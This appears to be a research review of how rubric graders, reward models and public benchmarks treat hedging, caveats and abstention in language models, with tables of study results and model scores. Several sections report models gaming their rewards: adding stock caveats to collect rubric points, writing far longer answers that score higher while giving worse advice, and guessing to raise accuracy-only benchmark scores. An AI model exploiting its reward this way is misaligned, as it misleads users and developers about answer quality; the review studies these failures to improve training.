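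A single grading error can reverse what the model learns from a response. Suppose two of four replies to the incomplete dosing question give a plain dose, one gives a stock caveat and one gives a conditional answer. Under the rewritten rubric, a correct grader gives them 5, 5, 5 and 8 points, so the stock caveat scores 0.75 below the average and training makes it less likely. If the grader wrongly credits the caveat with naming the missing fact, it scores 8 points, which is 1.5 above the new average, and training makes it more likely.

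Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench with each of these graders. The training reward rose, but scores from a panel of three stronger models fell.

Mahmoud and colleagues saw a similar divergence between the reward and the panel when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of criteria newly accepted by the training grader that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The better grader therefore avoided most of these errors but still made some that the model could learn from.

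They sorted 53,447 of these wrong awards by cause. The most common cause, at 32.9%, was that the criterion had two requirements and the response met only one. In another 16.6%, the response made the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier. The first error could easily occur with the rewritten dosing rubric, whose 3-point item has two requirements. A grader could award the points to a reply that mentions the kidneys but doesn't say what to do about them.

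Graders can also err in the other direction and mark down answers that hedge appropriately, which would discourage honest doubt.

### Higher scores and less appropriate answers

A rubric can mislead a model even if the grader applies every criterion correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, using the ordinary weighted sum as the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the model on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which the training did not use.

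Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These are averages over three training runs, and each run showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a second model, GPT-5.6-luna, also compared the answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

After training, the model wrote about four times as much text. When told "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One of these requires that the model not bury the advice to seek care in a long reply.

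The paper traces this to how the points add up. Giving the right advice about urgency takes medical judgement, whereas naming one more possible condition is easy. If both earn similar points, the model can make up for poor advice with enough easy additions. To check the incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a specific item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and paraphrasing an answer changed it by about 1 point.

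A stock caveat is about as easy to add as the name of a condition, so the same argument should apply to it. But the study doesn't show this directly, because its appropriateness score combines hedging with emergency referrals and the other themes. The study also attributes some of the untrained model's high score to conservative answers that failed most of the conversation-specific criteria, which makes it harder to say how much of the fall was a loss of useful caution.

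Training data alone didn't cause the fall, because appropriateness rose to 66.3 when the researchers instead had the same model imitate example answers from the same collection. The model's HealthBench coverage was 35.1, better than with reinforcement learning. But imitation lowered its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 65.2% to 59.5%.

### Comparing the remedies

Researchers have tried to make rubric rewards harder to exploit by changing how the grader awards points, how the points combine, and which criteria count at each step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly ignores some criteria during training. For models that describe images, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) penalizes hedging phrases beyond a set allowance. The table gives one main result for each remedy.

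| Remedy | Measure | Ordinary reward | With the remedy | Tested on hedging itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence checks (Fan and Yoon) | HealthBench, hard conversations | baseline | 2.5 to 3.2 points higher | No |
| Grouped criteria (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*) | Appropriateness | 26.0 | 36.8 | No |
| Dropping half the criteria (Yang and colleagues) | HealthBench, hard conversations | 28.2 | 30.1 | No |
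| Hedge penalty (*ClaimDiff-RL*) | Hedging phrases per 100 words | 1.75 | 0.89 | Yes, in image captions |

Fan and Yoon have the grader give three ratings for each criterion: whether the response meets it, whether the response contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The response gets credit for the lowest of the three. A lenient grader might accept a stock caveat as meeting the kidney criterion, but the response would still earn nothing if the grader noticed that it never mentions kidneys. However, the same grader gives all three ratings, so its mistakes may be related across them.

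They therefore added a second check. Before training, a language model wrote multiple-choice questions about the facts a good answer should contain. A small model then tried to answer these from the response alone, and its success added to the reward. They also paired each training question with a copy that changed one relevant fact, such as the patient's age, and gave each version its own rubric. This is close to the dosing example, except that the fact is changed instead of removed.

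Their full method also adjusts the weights and rewrites unclear criteria during training. For instance, "considers the patient's location" is too loose if the model should ask for the location. The gains in the table come from all these changes together. On PubMedQA, a set of yes/no/maybe biomedical research questions, the full method raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points over ordinary rubric training. These results are encouraging for answer quality, but they don't show whether the trained models hedged less often or in better places.

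*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups. A response earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the response does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care.

In the dosing example, a developer could combine stating the dose, naming the missing fact and explaining its effect into one group worth 8 points. An answer with the stock caveat would then earn 0 points instead of 5 when the fact is missing. When the fact is given, a failure clause against needless caveats would lower that answer's score from 2 to 0. A model could no longer make up for a useless caveat with the points for a correct dose.

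Grouping raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. Appropriateness still reached 34.9 when the grouped criteria kept their original wording and had no failure clauses. Several other methods that avoided scoring each item alone also raised appropriateness, including a grader that read the whole list and gave one overall score, which reached 36.7. Limiting response length made responses 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1.

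Failure clauses, the part of this method most like a penalty for needless hedging, added little. Appropriateness was 34.5 without them, and the 2.3-point difference is within the variation between runs. More importantly, even the best grouped reward left appropriateness far below the 54.1 the model had before training. Points still add up across groups, so the model can raise its reward by writing more.

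Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a method from educational testing. They estimate how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones, then find the overall quality that best explains all the verdicts. With this method, the average share of criteria met by a 4-billion-parameter model rose by 1.7 points. In principle, a caveat criterion that good and poor responses meet equally often should count for little. But the method assumes that better responses are always more likely to meet a criterion, so it could reduce the reward for a needless caveat without ever penalizing it.

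Yang and colleagues use **rubric dropout**, which removes a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. They score all responses to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the responses stay comparable. This is meant to keep the model from relying on a shortcut that satisfies one criterion, since that criterion is often absent.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and used the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the tests. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on hard HealthBench conversations peaked at 31.2 and then declined. Over the last 200 of 600 steps, it averaged 28.2 with the full rubric and 30.1 with half the criteria dropped. On science questions, dropping half the criteria raised the average from 50.4 to 57.4. Dropping criteria barely changed the best score during training, so its main benefit was a slower decline.

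HealthBench's context-awareness criteria partly test how a model handles missing information, since they cover, among other things, whether it asks clarifying questions when it needs to. At the end of training, the 8-billion-parameter model met 31.3% of these criteria with the full rubric and 44.0% with half the rubric's criteria dropped. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 34.0% and 34.5%, and dropping 30% of the criteria lowered its result to 26.7%. Each setting had only one training run, so the 8-billion-parameter model's large gain could be partly luck.

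Randomly dropping rubric criteria during training is unlikely to fix a badly written hedging item. If "acknowledges uncertainty, +3" applies in half of the training steps, a stock caveat earns an average of 1.5 extra points instead of 3, and it still never loses any. Yang and colleagues prove that, before the training algorithm rescales the rewards, dropping criteria at random changes only the scale of each response's average advantage. The incentive therefore still favors the caveat, but it is noisier.

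Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect further. If two criteria both reward caution and each is independently dropped half the time, at least one still counts 75% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together lowers this to 50%, and Yang and colleagues found that it worked better than dropping criteria independently at every model size they tried.

Of these studies, only *ClaimDiff-RL* measured hedging itself. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write detailed image captions, using a grader that compares each caption with the image and a reference caption. A model can avoid clear errors by hedging, as in "possibly red" or "a cat or a dog". The grader is therefore instructed to count a hedge as an error if the image makes the detail clear, and to accept it if the image is ambiguous.

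On top of this, a program searches the caption for phrases such as "perhaps", "might be" and "hard to tell". The caption gets one free hedge for every 90 words, and the reward shrinks for each one beyond that:

new reward = reward × e^(−0.1 × excess hedges)

A 200-word caption has two free hedges. With three hedges it keeps about 90% of its reward, and with seven it keeps about 61%.

The penalty cut hedging phrases to 0.89 per 100 words, from 1.75 for a model trained with the same grader's instructions but no penalty. On 160 test images with captions written by people, false claims fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.80. On a set of 3,000 images, the average number of errors compared with the reference captions rose from 0.52 to 0.68. Removing about half of the hedges therefore didn't clearly increase false claims, but it didn't make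 the captions more accurate overall either.

The trained model hedged a little less than the allowance of one hedge per 90 words (about 1.1 per 100 words). This suggests that the allowance influenced how much the model hedged more than the number of unclear details in the images did. The phrase list also includes words such as "about" and "around", which can express a reasonable approximation. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports how often the model hedged, but not whether the remaining hedges were about the unclear parts of an image.

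That would be a more serious weakness in medicine. The program only counts phrases, so a model could use its unpenalized hedge in both versions of the dosing question, even the one where the nurse has already said the patient's kidneys are normal.

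## Experiments on how graders and readers respond to hedged answers

Rewarding models for expressing honest doubt works only if the grader responds sensibly to it. Researchers have tested this by adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" to an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. Model graders mostly give hedged answers lower marks, even when the answers are right. Some also favour vague answers that never admit doubt, which is arguably worse.

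### Marking hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a test set of 2,000 answers to factual questions. People had already marked each answer right or wrong. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once to add an expression of certainty and once to add an expression of doubt. The expressions were the 20 most common of each kind in language models' writing. Graders received the question, a reference answer and one version of the response, and judged whether the response was correct.

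The table shows how often five graders accepted answers written by GPT-4, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong.

| Grader | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 91.7% | 88.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% |
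| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Every grader accepted fewer answers when they were hedged. (The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that liked hedges. Its separate results for the two sets of questions show a small drop instead, and the table uses those.)

With a correctness-only reward, GPT-4o's figures imply that an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.40 on average if the model states it plainly and 0.30 if it hedges. The plain version also earns more at every other probability of being right, including zero. A model trained with this grader would therefore learn to drop its hedges, even though the reward has no term for tone.

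This also undermines the proofs about scoring rules, which assume that the grader's verdict doesn't depend on the stated confidence. If the grader sees the confidence and marks low-confidence answers right less often, the model can score higher by stating a confidence above its chance of being marked right. Developers can avoid this by hiding the stated confidence from the grader.

A grader could reasonably read some of EMBER's doubtful phrases as denying or withholding the answer. These phrases, "seems unlikely", "I don't know" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", make up 21% of the doubtful ones. People had little trouble with them, however. Nine people marked 100 questions each, with three people assigned to each version. They were 87.3% accurate on the plain and confident versions and 87.0% accurate on the hedged one, although they agreed with each other somewhat less about hedged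 answers.

EMBER also includes 823 pairs of responses to an instruction, one right and one wrong, with no reference answer. GPT-4o picked the right response 93.3% of the time when neither was hedged and 88.3% when only the right one was. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is below chance. When both responses were hedged, GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.1%, almost the same as with no hedges. The bias therefore matters most when some responses hedge and others don't, and those are the groups from which a model trained with GRPO could learn where to hedge.

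Expressions of doubt can reverse a grader's preference between two models. Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger GPT model's responses to a weaker one's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after expressions of doubt were added to the stronger model's responses. Warning graders that such phrases might be deceptive, or asking them to reason before giving a verdict, reduced the bias but did not remove it.

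### Reward models and hedged answers

These graders are all old now, but newer reward models have the same problem. A reward model is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to give higher scores to responses that people would probably prefer. Developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions, using "The answer is" for the plain version and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" for the hedged one. They argue that a capable reward model should rank the four possible replies in this order:

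1. right and plain
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

The models usually preferred unhedged answers, whether or not those answers were right. Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was smallest, at 9.4 points, for an older model that had little accuracy to lose because it performed at about chance level even without hedges. For the four newer models, the drop was between 23 and 31 points.

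The table shows how often three of the newer models preferred a hedged right answer to an unhedged wrong one, before and after a correction. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, and PlausibleQA consists of factual questions with believable wrong answers.

| Reward model | Maths | MMLU | PlausibleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47% → 78% | 56% → 80% | 63% → 74% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27% → 68% | 46% → 73% | 67% → 81% |
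| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35% → 68% | 57% → 81% | 78% → 81% |

The correction changes the reward model's internal activity, the list of numbers from which it calculates its score. Fein and colleagues average these numbers over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents hedging. They remove the part of each response's activity that lies along this direction, so the score depends much less on whether the response hedges.

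The correction brought the average penalty for hedging close to zero in all four newer models. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models also treated hedges more sensibly. On MMLU questions where Skywork-Llama-8B could identify the right answer without hedges, it preferred the plain version of that answer 65% of the time, compared with 34% on questions where it couldn't. Before the correction, both figures were about 99%.

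But removing too much can be harmful. In a related test, the reward models chose between "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels on the same answer. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation between the preferred label and whether the answer was right fell from 0.35 to 0.13 after full removal, but half-strength removal left it unchanged. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full removal doubled the correlation, from 0.18 to 0.39. A developer would therefore have to tune the correction for each reward model. Fein and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected scores, so their results don't show that such a model would hedge better.

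### Correcting the preference for high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of identical responses, one with a confidence score from 0 to 3 and the other with a score from 7 to 10. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the version with the higher score, whether people had chosen or rejected the response. The researchers then trained language models with a correction for this bias.

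Leng and colleagues then tried two remedies. One, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on pairs of identical responses with different confidence scores. The model is trained to score the high-confidence version higher if people chose the response, and the low-confidence version higher if they rejected it. This doesn't require an answer key, since a response counts as good if people preferred it.

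PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. A program removes the stated confidence from the response before the reward model sees it, then calculates

reward = R + 2(R − A)(s − 0.5)

where R is the score without the confidence, A is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 1 and a response scores 3, the model earns 5 by stating 100% and 1 by stating 0%. If the response scores 0, the model earns −1 by stating 100% and 1 by stating 0%.

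This stops the reward model from favouring confidence for its own sake, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. Like the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, it rewards exaggeration. The model gets the highest reward by stating 100% when its expected score is above average and 0% otherwise. A response with 0% confidence also receives exactly A however bad it is, so the model has no incentive to improve answers whose expected score is below average.

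The table shows results for Llama-3-8B when it answered without writing out its reasoning. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and TruthfulQA uses questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 41.1% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 46.5% | 0.43 | 0.54 |
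| RLHF with confidence requested | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 | 44.1% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 | 47.0% | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 | 44.6% | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The third row shows the effect of the biased reward most clearly. When some training prompts included a request for a confidence score and the uncorrected reward model graded the replies, ECE on TruthfulQA rose to 0.55, close to the 0.56 that a model with the same accuracy would get by always stating 100%. Ordinary RLHF, without these requests, did not cause a comparable rise on these two tests.

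Both remedies lowered ECE a lot with little effect on accuracy, but they improved discrimination much less. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C had an ECE of 0.05 but an AUROC of only 0.58, slightly below the model's AUROC before RLHF. The model mostly learned to be less confident on average.

### Graders that favour vagueness

An answer can be noncommittal without expressing doubt. "Exercise helps with weight and supports health" is hard to prove wrong, and a reader might not notice how little information it gives. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write vaguer versions of answers to 100 questions, mostly about research on language processing. It compared the preferences of four reward models and three general-purpose models with the majority choice of three people.

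Both kinds of grader chose the vague version more often than people did, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. A vague rewrite removes information, whereas the hedges in the other experiments leave the answer intact, so this result doesn't show that graders favor caveats. But together the results suggest that a model unsure of a date may lose reward by writing "probably 1931" and gain some by writing confidently about "the interwar period".

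Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the vague response is labeled as worse. They did the same for four other features, including length and jargon. Average disagreement with people across all five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of it remained.

### Why the direction differs

The clearest evidence of graders crediting generic caveats comes from rubric training, where graders kept awarding points after the required content had disappeared from the responses. With a rubric item such as "acknowledges uncertainty", the grader has to look for a caveat, whereas EMBER's instructions were only to judge whether the response was correct. Instructions can also lead a grader to treat hedging as a fault. *PReMISE* (2026) gives its judge a list of signs that a response is exploiting a rubric, one of which is being deliberately vague throughout to avoid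 checkable claims. This is narrower than a ban on caveats, and a developer who wants a model to express honest doubt would need to keep that distinction.

Most rubrics give a caveat more chances to earn points than to lose them. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the total weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or disclaimer, while 8.6% rewarded avoiding something. Stock disclaimers can satisfy the safety items that reward inclusion, so a model that adds them to every answer would often gain points and seldom lose them.

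Whether a reference answer protects against bias depends on the grader. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers by 19 points when it had a reference, but lowered its accuracy in comparing pairs of answers without a reference by only 5 points. For Llama-3-70B, the drops were 3 points with a reference and 16.5 without. The two tasks used different questions and formats, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to trust a grader just because it has a reference answer.

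A reward model's preference for hedged answers also depends on the kind of question. Before its correction, AllenAI's reward model preferred a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one on 63% of PlausibleQA questions, but on 6% of maths questions. A developer who tested it only on PlausibleQA might conclude that it had no bias against hedging.

### How people respond

People's preferences are a plausible source of the reward models' bias, but the evidence is weaker than it first looks. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted expressions of doubt in datasets used to train an open reward model. These expressions appeared in 5.02% of the responses that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. When one response hedged and the other was plain, people chose the hedged one 9% less often.

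These differences are small, and the responses also differed in content. If a model hedges more often when it is wrong, people who judge only correctness will reject more hedged answers. The reward model trained on this data showed a much clearer difference, with average scores of 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for confident openings and −1.86 for doubtful openings. A reward model can evidently exaggerate a slight imbalance in its training data, or learn the imbalance without learning what caused it.

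Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people act on hedges. They showed 25 people in the United States 106 questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants could rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on about 90% of the answers with confident openings, nearly 90% of those with plain openings, and about 10% of those with doubtful openings. Leaving out a hedge therefore had much the same effect as claiming to be certain.

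In three further experiments, each with 25 new people, participants saw whole answers to 50 questions. For each question, they chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up, and then learned whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. Half of the answers were wrong, so relying on every answer would earn zero, as would looking up every one.

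- With confident wording on right answers and doubtful wording on wrong ones, people made the right choice 97% of the time.
- With five confidently worded errors among the first 20 answers, people averaged 76% during those 20 questions and 86% on the remaining 30, when the wording was reliable again.
- With five needlessly hedged right answers among the first 20, people averaged 66% at first, but 98% afterwards.

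Needless hedging therefore did more harm at first, but overconfidence did more lasting damage. People who had seen confident errors also became more willing to rely on doubtful answers, all of which were wrong. However, Zhou and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude careless ones, which probably raised these figures. The experiments also gave immediate feedback, whereas a chatbot's users may never learn that an answer was wrong.

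Models' ratings of how decisive a text sounds are only a rough substitute for people's. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that their correlation with average human ratings was 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.64 for the older GPT-4o, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This gap is a risk for the methods that train with a simulated reader.

### Combining preferences and rubrics

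A rubric's fixed bonus for hedging can offset a reward model's fixed penalty, but it gives the model no incentive to hedge doubtful answers more than reliable ones. Suppose hedging lowers the preference score by 0.10. If the rubric adds 0.15, the model gains 0.05 by hedging any answer, so it learns to hedge them all. If the rubric adds only 0.05, hedging always loses 0.05, and the model learns to stop. If it adds 0.10, hedging doesn't change the total score.

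The two biases can also produce opposite errors in the same model. AllenAI's reward model penalized hedging much more on maths than on PlausibleQA. With a reward model like this, a fixed reward for caveats could outweigh the penalty on PlausibleQA but not on maths. A model trained this way might then hedge every factual answer and state every maths answer without hedging, even if it was much better at the factual questions.

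At least one part of the reward has to depend on whether the doubt is justified, so adjusting the weights can't solve this problem. When an answer can be checked, a developer can grade it with the hedges removed and score the stated confidence separately. For other questions, the rubric has to distinguish useful doubt from stock caveats, and the developer should test the grader on matched pairs of responses before training with it.

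## What tests of released models show

Guessing can also raise a model's scores after training, because developers compare finished models on public benchmarks, most of which give no points for "I don't know". Tests that subtract points for wrong answers show large differences between released models. When they can't get a question right, some of the most capable models still answer most of the time, while others now usually decline.

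### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues first made their case against accuracy-only benchmarks in a September 2025 preprint from OpenAI. They explain hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, in two parts. The first part concerns the base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but has had no further training. They prove that such a model makes errors at a rate of roughly

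error rate ≳ 2 × misclassification rate

The misclassification rate is how often the same model, used as a classifier, confuses valid statements with false ones in an even mix of both. It has to be high for some facts, such as birthdays, because there is no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate the text very poorly.

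Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, and the second part of the argument is that benchmarks discourage this by rewarding guesses.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines). The exception is WildBench, which grades chat replies from 1 to 10. Even its rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair reply containing a hallucination. Language models grade answers in four of the ten benchmarks, so a convincing wrong answer may also be marked correct. The survey shows that benchmarks create an incentive to guess, but it doesn't measure how strongly developers respond to it.

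They think adding one more hallucination benchmark would not be enough. They contrast hallucination with a model's habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A single test can fix that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests, whereas abstaining lowers scores on nearly all of them.

### Stating the penalty in the question

They propose keeping the existing benchmarks and adding the penalty to each question, with an instruction to answer only above the matching confidence level, such as 90% for a penalty of 9 points. (For a 75% threshold, the preprint lists a penalty of 2 points, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams for people, such as India's JEE, already use penalties, and the American SAT once did.

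If each question states the penalty for wrong answers, developers don't have to agree on the right one. A single model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it answers, whereas under a hidden penalty a cautious model scores better when the penalty is high and a bold model scores better when it is low. A tester can also raise the stated confidence threshold and check that the model abstains more and makes fewer errors, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration.

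All this requires a model that adjusts to the instruction. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The small model that Wu, Liu and colleagues trained with stated thresholds also barely changed its refusal rate. Neither result is strong evidence about the leading models of late 2026, since the first is a single question from May 2025 and the second comes from a training run that failed.

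The scheme also allows only three outcomes: right, wrong and "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out hedging, omitting a doubtful detail and asking a question. They still prefer it to the usual two outcomes, and it would be easy to add to existing tests.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

The best-documented current test with a penalty is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it to measure both what a model knows and whether it abstains when it doesn't know. The first version had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000, because the firm removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Models answer without search or other tools.

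Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports three main numbers:

- accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right
- the net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong
- the hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its accuracy is 60%, its net score is 50, and its hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of wrong and declined ones) is 10/40, or 25%. The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

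The hallucination rate is easy to misread. This model's rate is 25%, but it answers only 10% of the questions wrong. The rate is also easy to improve by hedging everything. If the model declined 20 of the questions it now gets right, it would make the same 10 errors, but its hallucination rate would fall to 10/60, or 17%. Its net score would fall from 50 to 30, correctly reflecting the loss of 20 right answers. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis, at 1%, but was nowhere near the top on accuracy or net score.

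The three numbers show how often a model abstains instead of giving a wrong answer, which is useful. But none of them uses a stated probability, so they don't measure calibration.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55%. Their net scores, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, were 16 and 33, so Gemini 3 Pro must have answered about 40% of the questions wrongly and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 22%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would have ranked Gemini 3 Pro slightly higher, even though it made nearly twice as many errors.

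The table shows the same calculation for some later models, based on published scores. The "neither" column covers questions that the model declined or answered only in part. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 33 |
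| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score at the start of November 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy. When Fable 5.1 gave a full answer, it was wrong about 24% of the time, compared with about 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The trade-off is that Gemini 4 Carbon left more than a third of the questions without a full answer.

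Net scores have risen quickly since Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test. At launch, even the best models scored only slightly above 0, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led because of its low hallucination rate, while the OpenAI and xAI models near the top ranked high mainly because of their accuracy.

Since then, the companies' models have moved in different directions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong answers to 92% of the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, whose accuracy was 4 points higher. This is good evidence that a model can guess much less without getting fewer questions right.

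Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain than its predecessor did, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, but its net score rose by 7 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same tendency in Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Compared with Fable 5, it gave right answers to another 1.8% of the questions and wrong answers to another 1.8%, so the net score didn't change.

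Memorization probably doesn't explain these results. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

### How the ranking depends on the penalty

Whether Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon is better depends on the penalty for an error. This table applies four penalties to the two models' answers on version 1.1.

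| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. It may well be the better choice for someone who can easily check the answers, such as a programmer who will run the code anyway. A nurse checking a dose would be far better off with Gemini 4 Carbon.

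However, the table assumes that the models would give the same answers under every penalty. Fable 5.1 might abstain much more if the question stated a 9-point penalty for errors. The published scores don't show whether it would, and this possibility is why Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty.

### Do evaluations now reward abstaining?

Some tests reward caution, but accuracy still counts for more. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index, a single score for comparing models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a combined weight of 45% to four evaluations that count only successes, so a wrong answer on them scores the same as no answer.

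One of these four is HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A model gets credit only if its first answer matches the key. Its confidence doesn't affect its score, so a higher score is not evidence of better calibration.

AA-Omniscience has a weight of 15%, of which 10% is for accuracy and 5% is for a low hallucination rate. The 5% sounds small, but it changes the incentives on this test a great deal. Take Fable 5.1, with 68 right answers out of 100, 22 wrong and 10 neither. The two parts together contribute

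10 × 0.68 + 5 × (1 − 22/32) = 8.36

points to the index. The effect of changing a single answer would be:

| Change | New contribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer becomes an abstention | 8.52 | +0.16 |
| A wrong answer becomes a right one | 8.51 | +0.15 |
| An abstention becomes a right answer | 8.35 | −0.01 |

When Fable 5.1's current answer is wrong, it would gain about as much by declining the question as by answering it correctly, which is a strong reward for abstaining. But the last row is perverse, because answering a question correctly instead of declining it should never lower a score. The correct answer reduces the number of questions Fable 5.1 didn't get right from 32 to 31, while the number of errors stays at 22, so the hallucination rate rises from 69% to 71%.

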